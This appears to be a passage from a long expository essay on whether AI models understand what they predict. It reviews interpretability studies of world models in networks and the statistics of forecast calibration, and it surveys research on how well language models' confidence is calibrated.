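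Vafa and colleagues had similar results with Othello. They trained networks to predict moves and then gave them small new tasks that depended on the board. One score measured whether a network gave the same answer when two games led to the same board, and another measured whether it gave different answers for different boards. A perfect score on each was 1. The transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An identical transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't made the trained one more likely to use the board in a new task. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the wrong reconstructions often allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Apparently the networks had learned just enough about the board to choose a legal move.

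This doesn't contradict the interventions on Othello-GPT. A network can use a representation for the task it was trained on but fail to use it when learning something else. That is still a serious limitation, because according to Queloz and Beckmann, the point of an internal model is that it helps with unfamiliar problems.

### Why the better predictor was Kepler

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) changes how one should interpret the orbit experiment, because it found that the network of Vafa and colleagues represented space poorly. The network's designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training neighboring positions were no more related than distant ones. Even after training, Liu and colleagues could recover the positions from the network's representations of these tokens with an R² of only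 about 0.86. Without accurate distances, the network was very unlikely to represent gravity.

They trained new networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Then they trained linear probes to detect the force on the planet and the dimensions of its elliptical orbit.

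| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue the curve, as Kepler would. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but if they are close together, they roughly determine where the planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all the network needs to apply Newton's law.

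The network with the longer record also made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose the better predictor, hoping to get the deeper model, would therefore have chosen Kepler's model over Newton's. This fits the calculation in bits, where Newton's laws had no advantage on planets alone. The simulations in both studies also left out the planets' pull on one another. Including it would have favored a Newtonian model.

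Liu and colleagues describe the Keplerian network as effectively memorizing its training data. This is rather harsh, because the dimensions of an ellipse are real features of an orbit, and a network that can find them for a new planet has learned something general. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, it understands orbits, though less deeply than Newton did.

The evidence for these internal models is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions, so they showed that the networks contain the force or the ellipse, but not that the networks use it. An R² of 0.9 is fairly high too, so each network contains a good deal of information about the other's model. It would help to test the networks on a planet that a passing star knocks into a new orbit. A network that calculates forces could continue from the new position and velocity, while one that fits an ellipse to the last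 100 positions would for some time mix positions from two orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that a mechanistic model would do better in situations unlike its training.

### Arithmetic by many routes

Research on arithmetic in language models has found a less clear-cut case than orbits, where a network either represents a few laws or doesn't. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates from memorized sums that the answer is around 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that Llama-3 does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many of which work only for a limited range of numbers. This finding seemed to support skeptics who doubt that language models have any general grasp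 of addition.

A 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues complicates that conclusion. They found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It uses circles of sizes 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months as the researchers had expected. On the circle of size 5, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but all four have different positions on the circle of size 20. This is much closer to a general method than to a list of remembered sums, and it may exist alongside the heuristics.

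Queloz and Beckmann conclude that it is a mistake to look for a single place where a language model's understanding resides. They call language models "polyphonic" because many mechanisms of varying quality contribute to each answer. On their revised definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", mechanisms that reflect the structure of the task and would reliably get it right. The case has to activate these mechanisms, the model has to apply them correctly, and they have to control the answer. A general method that seldom controls the answer gives the model deep understanding that has little influence on what it does.

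On this view, a model can understand something and still give a wrong answer. Language models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions". Researchers have found a circuit that correctly evaluates the form of such arguments, but other mechanisms that respond to their content outweigh it. Models have also failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

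Right answers can also be misleading evidence of understanding. Researchers trained GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and it did so reliably, but partly by relying on the names of actors who happened to appear more often in one kind of review. When the researchers replaced a name with one associated with the opposite kind, the model's classification often changed.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and other researchers concluded that a network that predicts a Manhattan taxi's next turn was far from having learned the street map, because it sometimes implied impossible streets and coped badly with detours. Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas reported in 2026 that the network does contain an accurate map, but represents the current position on it too weakly on long or unusual trips. They already favored the internal-model view, so an independent check of their diagnosis would be valuable.

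The polyphonic conception may make claims of understanding too hard to refute, since a defender can always say that the right mechanism was present but something else interfered with it. The parentheses experiment shows how to answer this objection. Someone who blames a failure on interference should be able to find the right mechanism and improve the model's answers by strengthening it. Until researchers have done that, the failure should count as evidence against the model's understanding.

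Another worry is that if a coalition of heuristics can amount to understanding, a large enough collection of shortcuts might also qualify. Queloz and Beckmann require the mechanisms to reflect the structure of the task. The addition example arguably meets this condition, because the size of a sum and its last digit follow from the numbers being added. An actor's name has no such connection to whether a review is positive. But mechanisms can reflect a task's structure to different degrees, and the definition doesn't say how much is enough. Vafa and colleagues would add that a description of a network's mechanisms may not predict how it behaves on new data, which is why they test how it learns.

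Deflationists can accept all these findings and still deny that the model understands anything. Searle's rule book could include a diagram of the airways in symbols that he can't read, and he could use it to answer questions without understanding coughs. Queloz and Beckmann would reply that a doctor still has to distinguish a model that tracks how a disease works from one that repeats medical phrases, and that whatever words she uses to do so will serve the same purpose as "understanding". This is a good argument that the distinction matters in practice, but it doesn't refute Searle, who could accept the distinction and say that neither model understands.

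### What would settle the matter for the cough

Accurate prediction is good evidence that a network has found some regularity in its subject, but weak evidence about which one. Researchers have to compare specific possibilities to identify it. The questions about aliskiren and invented drugs allow this comparison for the doctor's model, because a model that relied on word associations or on a drug's place in the pathway would probably get some of them wrong.

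Queloz and Beckmann discuss an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that shows how the next step could work. Jack Lindsey and colleagues described to the model a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and had it name one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a reasonable answer because she may have preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description didn't mention that disease, but the researchers found features for it inside the model, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a bile duct disorder.

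For the cough, researchers could look for a representation of whether a drug blocks the enzyme, using invented drugs so that the probe can't rely on familiar names. They could then switch off that representation for one of the drugs. If the model uses the mechanism to predict the cough, it should stop predicting one, and its answers about bradykinin should change to match, but not its answers about the color of the pill. Following Vafa and colleagues, they could also teach the model a made-up laboratory score that depends on bradykinin, using only a few examples, and test whether it applies the score correctly to other drugs.

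The same intervention could show whether the model's calibration is related to its understanding. If researchers made it unclear inside the model whether losartan blocks the enzyme, the model's 80% confidence in losartan should fall. If the confidence stayed at 80%, it would come from something else, such as how familiar the question looked, even if it closely matched the model's accuracy.

Success on all these tests would be strong evidence that the model understands the cough in Queloz and Beckmann's sense. A failed probe would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might represent the enzyme in a form that the probe can't detect, or in several places at once. If the model also failed with the invented drugs and couldn't learn the new score, it had most likely learned only which drug names go with which side effects.

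## How well calibrated a forecaster can be while knowing nothing

A model that had learned only which drug names go with which side effects could still be well calibrated on ordinary exam questions. Statisticians and economists, usually using rain as their example, have found that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the weather.

### Three forecasters and 100 days

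Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 30% every day. B says 60% on 40 days, of which 24 are rainy, and 10% on the other 60 days, of which 6 are rainy. C says 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one. All three are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21, 0.15 and 0.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that explains the difference. Take all the days on which a forecaster gave the same forecast f, and let r be the share of those days on which it rained. With r in place of the true chance, the earlier formula for the expected Brier penalty gives the average penalty on those days:

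(f − r)² + r(1 − r)

The term (f − r)² is the calibration gap, squared. The term r(1 − r) measures how mixed the days are, and it is zero if they were all wet or all dry. Now average over all the forecasts, weighting each by how often the forecaster used it, and let m be the overall share of rainy days, here 0.3. The average of r is m, so

average of r(1 − r) = m(1 − m) − average of (r − m)²

Putting the two together gives Murphy's decomposition:

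Brier score = average of (f − r)² − average of (r − m)² + m(1 − m)

He called these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. For B, resolution is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06.

The table adds a forecaster D, who sorts the days as B does but says 90% instead of 60% and 40% instead of 10%.

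| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

D has the worst score but knows more about the weather than A does. Anyone with D's record could replace 90% with 60% and 40% with 10% to get B's forecasts, but no such relabeling can improve A's. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show that a user can also correct D's forecasts without waiting for the full record. Each time D says 90%, the user substitutes the share of earlier 90% days on which it rained. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the whole calibration error, whatever the weather. They conclude that expertise lies in sorting the days, and that people should judge experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

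Calibration is still useful to whoever acts on the forecast. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes someone 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet causes her 4, so she should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains that someone who has only a calibrated forecast can't do better than treat it as the true probability. With A's forecasts, she carries the umbrella every day and ends up with 70 units of annoyance. With B's she ends up with 40, and with C's she has none. Calibration lets her use the forecasts as if they were true probabilities, but how much they help her depends on their resolution.

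### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A forecaster is coherent if his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can sell him a set of bets that is certain to lose him money. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next day's must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run.

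Suppose he says 70%. By his own lights, there is a 70% chance that the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) will exceed his forecast by 0.3, and a 30% chance that it will fall short by 0.7. His expected error is therefore

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The same is true every day, whatever has happened before, so he expects his errors to cancel out like the wins and losses from a long series of fair bets. He must expect this for any endless selection of days, such as Mondays or days after rain, if he selects each day before seeing its weather.

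The theorem is about what the forecaster expects, and he could be badly wrong. Joseph Kadane, who commented on the article, imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person's beliefs are coherent, but his forecasts will soon be wrong.

Dawid wrote that his result had shaken his confidence that the theory of coherence applies everywhere. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature he thinks the day is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and 80% of days turn out warmer. Most people would tell him to aim higher. But a coherent forecaster has already taken the whole record into account and gave lasting miscalibration a probability of zero, so correcting his forecasts because of it would be incoherent. Dawid thought he should correct them anyway. Kadane replied that the forecaster's original probabilities already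 determine how he will respond to any possible record, so he has no reason to change them. Kadane seems right about the ideal forecaster, but he conceded that no human could specify such probabilities in full, so Dawid's advice is better for real forecasters.

Dawid wondered whether some coherent forecaster might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that this is impossible. If the forecaster's method determines each forecast from the past, some possible sequence of weather will make his forecasts miscalibrated. For example, it could rain on every day he gives less than a 50% chance of rain and on no other day. Each forecast would then be at least 50 points away from how often it rained on the days he gave that forecast.

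### How to be calibrated whatever the weather does

The forecaster can escape by choosing his forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that some randomized method works against every sequence of wet and dry days. For any margin ε, however small,

Pr(calibration error after t days < ε) > 1 − ε

once t is large enough. Nature may know the method and all the past forecasts, but it has to choose each day's weather before the forecaster makes his random choice. Journals repeatedly turned the article down without review because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

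*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof, which Hart found in 1995, that treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, he could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10%. For example, he would say 70% only when the true chance was between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, luck would move the share of rainy days by at most about 5 more points, leaving it between 60% and 80%. The forecaster can therefore keep his error to 10 points against any strategy he knows.

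The remaining step uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a game with finitely many strategies, if a player has a good enough reply to each random strategy of his opponent, then he also has one random strategy that is good enough against all of them. This is surprising because such reasoning is usually invalid. For example, the fact that every child has a mother doesn't mean that one woman is the mother of all children. The reasoning works in games because players can randomize. In matching pennies, a player who knows whether his opponent will show heads or tails can always win. If he doesn't know, neither choice is sure to win, but by tossing his coin he wins half the time on average, whatever his opponent does.

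In Hart's proof, the forecaster also needs N³ days to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/N. An error of 10 percentage points takes 1,000 days, and an error of one point takes a million days, or about 2,700 years.

The minimax proof shows only that a method exists, but other proofs construct one. The simplest method, forecast hedging, needs only a record of past errors. Suppose there have been 6 more rainy days than predicted among the days when the forecaster said 40%, and 3 fewer among the days when he said 50%. He now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so the weighted errors cancel out (1/3 × 6 = 2/3 × 3). If it rains, he expects the 40% record to get worse and the 50% record to get better, and if it stays dry, the reverse. The expected net damage is small and is the same in both cases, so even an adversary who controlled the weather would gain nothing by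 choosing one over the other. The forecaster can always find a neighboring pair like this, or a forecast with no error so far, because days with a forecast of 0% can't have fewer rainy days than predicted and days with a forecast of 100% can't have more.

Nothing in this method involves clouds, air pressure or seasons. The forecaster ends up calibrated because he keeps balancing his books.

A tester could look for patterns that the forecaster missed. Suppose the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days and two wet days. A forecast of 50% every day is calibrated overall, and also on the odd days alone and the even days alone. But a tester who looks only at days that follow two dry ones will find that it always rains. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, describe a later theorem on such checks, by Vohra and two other economists. It shows that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated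 on every selection of days that a computer program could pick out in advance. Foster and Vohra point out that the theorem guarantees that past forecasts will eventually fit the past weather, but not that the next forecasts will be close to the true probabilities.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A city may not be able to screen out forecasters who know nothing about the weather by using a better test. Suppose the test uses only the forecasts and the weather, reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days, and gives anyone who announces the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather turns out to be.

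A test that lasts one day shows why. If the forecaster says 50%, and 50% is the true chance of rain, the test has to pass him at least 95% of the time. It can only do that by passing him whether or not it rains, so anyone who says 50% passes.

A forecaster who says 50% every day will fail a longer test if it rains every day, but the minimax argument still applies. If he knew how nature chose the weather, he could announce the true probabilities and pass. This holds even if nature chooses at random among several ways of making weather, since the mixture has true probabilities of its own. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each of nature's strategies, so by the minimax argument he has one randomized strategy that is good against all of them. Keeping the test secret doesn't do much to stop him, because he can treat it as a random draw from the possible tests. If each of those tests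 would pass someone who announced the true probabilities, a test drawn at random from them would too.

The Brier score ranks A, B and C correctly, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the city would have to choose a passing score. If each day has an independent 30% chance of rain, 0.21 is the best score anyone can expect, but it is a poor score if C's forecasts are possible. A strict passing score would reject some forecasters who know everything there is to know. The city can use a scoring rule to compare two forecasters without a passing score, but not to certify one on his own.

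Shmaya extended the result to practically any test of one expert's predictions, including tests that may never produce a verdict. Foster and Vohra take such results as evidence against the idea that data alone can verify a theory. That seems right, but the theorem assumes a tester who has no opinion about which theories are plausible and must be ready to pass any of them, which is rarely the position of a scientist or a patient choosing a doctor.

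### Ways to catch an ignorant forecaster

One solution is to compare forecasters with each other. In a test that Foster and Vohra credit to Feinberg and Stewart, each forecaster has to be calibrated even on days selected by what the others said. A fails this test against B, because it rains on 60% of the 40 days when A says 30% and B says 60%. B passes against A but fails against C, because it never rains on the 16 days when B says 60% and C says 0%. An ignorant forecaster can't plan for this test unless he knows how his rivals make their forecasts. But at least one forecaster has to be informed for the test to work. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if nobody knows the truth, a group of forecasters can pass a comparative test without coordinating.

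Another way to catch an ignorant forecaster relies on the limits of computers. Sandroni's ignorant forecaster has a winning strategy, but he may be unable to compute it. Fortnow and Vohra devised a fast test based on factoring. Some sequences of wet and dry days, read as 1s and 0s, spell out a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails the test if he didn't give the right factors a high probability when they appeared. One who knows how nature produces the sequence will pass, but an ignorant one would have to factor the number himself, which computer scientists believe is too slow for numbers with hundreds of digits. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should distrust a forecaster who passes a simple test with a vastly more complicated method.

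Shmaya's theorem covers only tests that use the forecasts actually made. If a tester can examine the whole method, including what it would have forecast if the weather had been different, there are tests that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes and an ignorant one fails. These tests may take extremely long to expose the ignorant forecaster. This result fits well with the importance that Hills and the internal-model view give to altered cases, since a record of what happened is easier to fake than answers about what would have happened.

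Finally, the tester can draw on some knowledge of the weather and assume that it follows patterns people can learn from data. She can then ask the forecaster to name a date by which he will have learned them, and judge only the predictions he makes after that date. She will wrongly fail an expert if her assumption is false, but most people would happily accept that risk.

### Calibration within many groups

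A stricter standard requires a forecaster to be calibrated within many groups of cases as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Their concern was fairness. For example, a bank could assign everyone in a poor neighborhood the neighborhood's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated there but would hurt the residents who were likely to repay.

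Suppose the barometer falls before B's 40 wetter days and not before the other 60. A's forecast of 30% is then 30 points too low when the barometer falls and 20 points too high when it doesn't. To be calibrated in both groups with one forecast for each, a forecaster has to say 60% and 10%, as B does. A forecaster who must be calibrated in more groups has to make finer distinctions, and one who had to be calibrated on every possible group of days would have to make the same forecasts as C.

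Meeting that extreme demand would take nearly perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the groups to large ones that a simple computation can identify, such as people who share four particular attributes. Their algorithm finds a group whose predictions are off, corrects them, and repeats until no such group remains. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to a million roughly triples it, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

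Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, start from a different question, which is whether anyone could tell a predictor's world from the real one. Suppose a program predicts each patient's chance of surviving for five years. For each patient, a computer tosses a coin weighted by that prediction to produce a simulated outcome. A medical board then receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes. The predictor passes if, for every test A that the board might run,

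|Pr(A accepts a real case) − Pr(A accepts a simulated case)| ≤ ε

How hard it is to pass depends on what the board can see. If it sees only the forecast and the outcome, passing amounts to ordinary calibration, as Gopalan and Hu explain. If it also sees the patient's file, passing is essentially the same as multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues also consider boards that can run the program on any patient, including those outside the sample, or read its code.

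If the board sees only files and forecasts, a program needs to be only moderately larger than the board's tests to pass them. If the board can also ask the program about other patients, passing can take almost as much computation as working out the true probabilities, under a plausible assumption about how hard a certain counting problem is. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should be able to query an algorithm, not merely read its past predictions.

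### Understanding or finer prediction

These stronger demands rule out forecasters like A and seem to bring calibration closer to understanding. Consider the patient whose cough began a month before she first took lisinopril. If "cough began before the drug" is one of the groups, a multicalibrated model can't be as confident in losartan for her as for everyone else unless losartan is equally good for her. If the groups also include "the drug blocks the enzyme", the model has to treat such drugs differently wherever that difference matters. Someone who regards understanding as competence could reasonably say that the model understands more with each group it gets right.

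But the person who chose the groups may have supplied most of the insight. She knew that the timing of the cough and the enzyme mattered, while the model only had to match a frequency in each group. The guarantee also covers only cases drawn from the same population as the examples, so it doesn't extend to an invented drug. And because it concerns only the predictions, Kepler's laws and Newton's would both do well on any grouping of ordinary planetary positions, and a table that happened to contain all the right answers would do better than either.

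Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a predictor can pass every feasible test without any insight. Suppose a fixed rule determines each person's outcome, giving half of them one result and half the other, but the rule is so complicated that no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing. A predictor that says 50% for everyone will then pass. They describe this as "the best computationally feasible understanding of Nature". It is the best feasible prediction, but calling it "understanding" is generous, since the predictor is wrong about how every outcome came about. They acknowledge that a person can learn an incorrect model whose error no efficient inspection will detect.

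Calibration also doesn't measure how certain a forecaster is of his own probability. One forecaster may say 30% after studying fifty years of records, and another after seeing rain on three days out of ten. Their forecasts are identical today, but a wet week should change the second one much more. In *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman discusses results showing that no scoring rule gives a learner an incentive to report this uncertainty faithfully, as the Brier score does for the forecast itself, because nobody observes a true probability to check it against. One of her readers replied that a researcher can sometimes estimate one, for example by having many people independently label the same case. That is true, but it doesn't help with most questions, which have a single answer and are scored only once.

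### What the theorems imply for language models

Foster and Vohra's theorem refutes any general argument that a calibrated forecaster must know its subject. It doesn't follow that calibrated language models are ignorant, because they don't forecast the same way. The ignorant forecaster learns the outcome after every forecast and adjusts the next one to keep its stated probabilities close to the observed frequencies. A deployed model usually isn't told whether its last answer was right, and its weights don't change. It also learned its probabilities by training on log loss, which rewards resolution as well as calibration, whereas forecast hedging aims only at calibration.

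The lack of feedback makes a model's calibration somewhat more informative. According to Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), a coherent person who isn't told the outcomes should expect to be calibrated on a set of questions she regards as interchangeable only if she also regards them as independent. Someone who suspects that she is generally overconfident doesn't regard them as independent, because learning that one answer was wrong would make her doubt the others. A model that is calibrated on new questions without feedback must therefore have been lucky or have gained some information in training, though perhaps only how often it gets that kind of question right.

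Good calibration also depends on the new questions resembling the old ones. A model that always gives the same confidence to the same question is in the same position as Oakes's forecaster. A tester who knows the model's answers can select the questions it answers confidently but wrongly, and the model will look badly overconfident on them even though it hasn't changed.

A language model can achieve calibration easily in a way that a weather forecaster can't, because it rates its confidence in its own answers and can choose what to answer. A model that replied "the Eiffel Tower" to every question about drugs, with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated and have a perfect Brier score of 0. Finlay and colleagues kept a separate reward for correct answers partly to prevent this. They also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen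 wrong one, with ties counting as half. Applied to rainy and dry days, AUROC is 0.5 for A, about 0.79 for B and 1 for C. Even small base models that are often wrong can be calibrated, so a report that a model is calibrated means little without its accuracy and some measure of resolution.

The doctor could learn more by comparing the model with a pharmacologist, as in Feinberg and Stewart's test. Suppose the model recommends losartan with 80% confidence for each of 80 patients with a cough. The pharmacologist says 90% for the 70 whose cough began after they started lisinopril, and 10% for the 10 who were already coughing. If her numbers are right, losartan is the correct choice for 63 of the 70 and 1 of the 10, or 64 of the 80 patients. The model's 80% is then perfectly calibrated, and the doctor can tell only from the comparison that it didn't depend on when the cough began.

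## What the calibration of language models has been found to track

When a model assigns losartan a probability of 80%, the number might reflect how hard the question is for anyone or what this particular model knows. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic investigated whether models have information about what they themselves know. The models had 800 million to 52 billion weights and were far weaker than today's, but later studies build on the researchers' methods.

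### Early evidence that models know what they know

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, first measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, using the probability a model assigned to each answer letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, as long as the prompt listed the lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. Both calibration and accuracy got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", so good calibration depended partly on the question format.

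For questions without options, the researchers had a model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability it gave to "True" predicted fairly well whether the answer was right, and predicted it better when the model first saw many of its own attempts at the question. But the model was still being asked about the world, since whether losartan is the right drug doesn't depend on who suggested it.

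They therefore also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the chance that they would answer it correctly. If a model got a question right in 12 of 20 attempts, the correct prediction was 60%. Models trained this way on trivia could also separate the math and programming questions they could answer from the ones they couldn't, although their percentages were poorly calibrated on these subjects. The predictions rose when the prompt included a document that answered the question or a hint for a math problem, even though the models had been trained only on questions without such help.

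These mixed results explain the "mostly" in the title. Kadavath and colleagues reasoned that a model must have some knowledge of its own knowledge if it can predict with good calibration whether it can answer a question. But they acknowledged that it might instead have learned which questions are hard in general.

### Why predicting text produces calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic calibration, which relies on how much a model's sampled answers agree and doesn't require the model to judge anything. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1. For most math problems, a program extracted the final answer. For other questions, a second language model reduced each response to a short answer and grouped the matching answers.

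The questions came from four collections: grade-school word problems, harder math problems, trivia, and facts chosen because GPT models found them difficult. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion weights and included both base models and post-trained ones. Each answered in a short phrase, in a full sentence or after a chain of thought, for a total of more than 650 evaluations. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without a chain of thought.

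This is surprising because a base model's training scores it on tokens, not on whether its answers are right. The explanation starts with a model that is miscalibrated. Suppose that on certain questions it gives its favorite answer 70% of the time, in one wording or another, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of its favorite by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3. The favorite would then get 60% and the other answers 40%. Log loss would rise by 0.154 when the favorite is right and fall by 0.288 when it is wrong, so the average change would be

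0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023

The model can therefore lower its loss by correcting its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible, since developers train base models for a long time to lower this loss, but only weaker versions of the claim have been proved.

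A model has to adjust its answers one token at a time, which makes some adjustments harder than others. Suppose its answer to the doctor begins with "Losartan" 40% of the time, with "Amlodipine" (another blood pressure drug) 20% of the time, and with "Try" 40% of the time. Three quarters of the answers that begin with "Try" go on to recommend losartan, so losartan's total is 70%. To lower the total to 60%, the model has to reduce "Losartan" to about 34%, raise "Amlodipine" to about 27% and reduce "Try" only slightly, to about 39%. It can set the probability of "Try" correctly only if it has some information about how an answer that begins that way will end. So calibration should appear where a model can predict its own answer before it starts to write.

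Nakkiran and colleagues tested this directly by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. The add-on didn't need an answer key, because it predicted only what the model would say. They ran the test on base models of five sizes, with all three styles of answer, using the grade-school problems. The models whose answers the add-on could predict well also tended to be well calibrated.

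### What post-training and chain of thought change

This explanation depends on log loss, so there is no reason to expect calibration after training with a different goal. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If its most likely answer has a 60% chance of being right, it scores highest by giving that answer every time. Its sampled answers will then all be the same, which counts as 100% confidence, but its accuracy will be only 60%.

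Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest comparison was between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained further on example responses, a step that also uses log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on people's preferences between responses, was much less well calibrated.

This damage may be partly superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that they could make reward-trained models fairly well calibrated on several tests just by adjusting the temperature, so the models had kept much of the information about which answers were doubtful. But *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the answers of Llama 2's chat version depended more on how a question was worded than those of its base version, a problem that adjusting the temperature wouldn't obviously fix.

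Developers can also choose a reward that gives the model an incentive to preserve its uncertainty, since calibration suffers without that incentive. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward with two parts. The first part favors correct answers, and the second encourages the model's sampled answers to agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong.

Chain of thought disturbs calibration for a different reason. A model usually can't predict its answer to a hard math problem until it has worked through the problem, so it can't make the adjustments that calibration needs. On the grade-school problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts went wrong, so the share of attempts that gave that answer was well below 100%.

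### Anticipating an answer without knowing whether it is right

Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration when the model answered directly. Even models with a billion weights or fewer were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options. A model that knows little about a subject can be calibrated if its answers are scattered enough.

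This makes semantic calibration poor evidence of understanding. If small, inaccurate base models are as well calibrated as large, accurate ones, a doctor who learns that a base model is calibrated has learned almost nothing about how well it understands pharmacology.

The theory also suggests that a base model's confidence tracks how often its training text gives each answer in similar contexts. The model has to predict its own answers, but it doesn't need a way to tell which one is right. Training ties its confidence to the text, because a model that keeps giving losartan 70% in contexts where the text says losartan 60% of the time has a higher loss than it needs to. If the text is mostly right, matching it is nearly the same as matching the facts. The two differ for common misconceptions, and Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on a test made up of these would be consistent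 with their theory.

Still, a calibrated base model apparently has information about its own answer before writing any of it, even though nobody trained it to have that information.

### Confidence that models put into words

Users usually see only one answer from an assistant, so researchers have also studied the confidence it states. In small post-trained models, this stated confidence is very poorly calibrated. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion weights report nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Gemma-3-4B got only 16% of hard ten-option questions right. Its token probabilities were off by 50 percentage points on average, and its stated confidence was off by 78.

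Models that reason at length are better calibrated. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six such models with similar models that don't, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia, for example, one reasoning model had a calibration error of 0.042 and its counterpart 0.129, although the two were almost equally accurate (73% and 72%).

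Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence. In one example, a model had settled on the correct answer, the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. Its confidence rose when it recalled another fact that fit, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. Over many questions, the reasoning models became better calibrated as their reasoning went on, and their calibration became much worse when the researchers removed steps such as backtracking and exploring alternatives. Telling a model to reason about its confidence helped less than letting it reason about the question.

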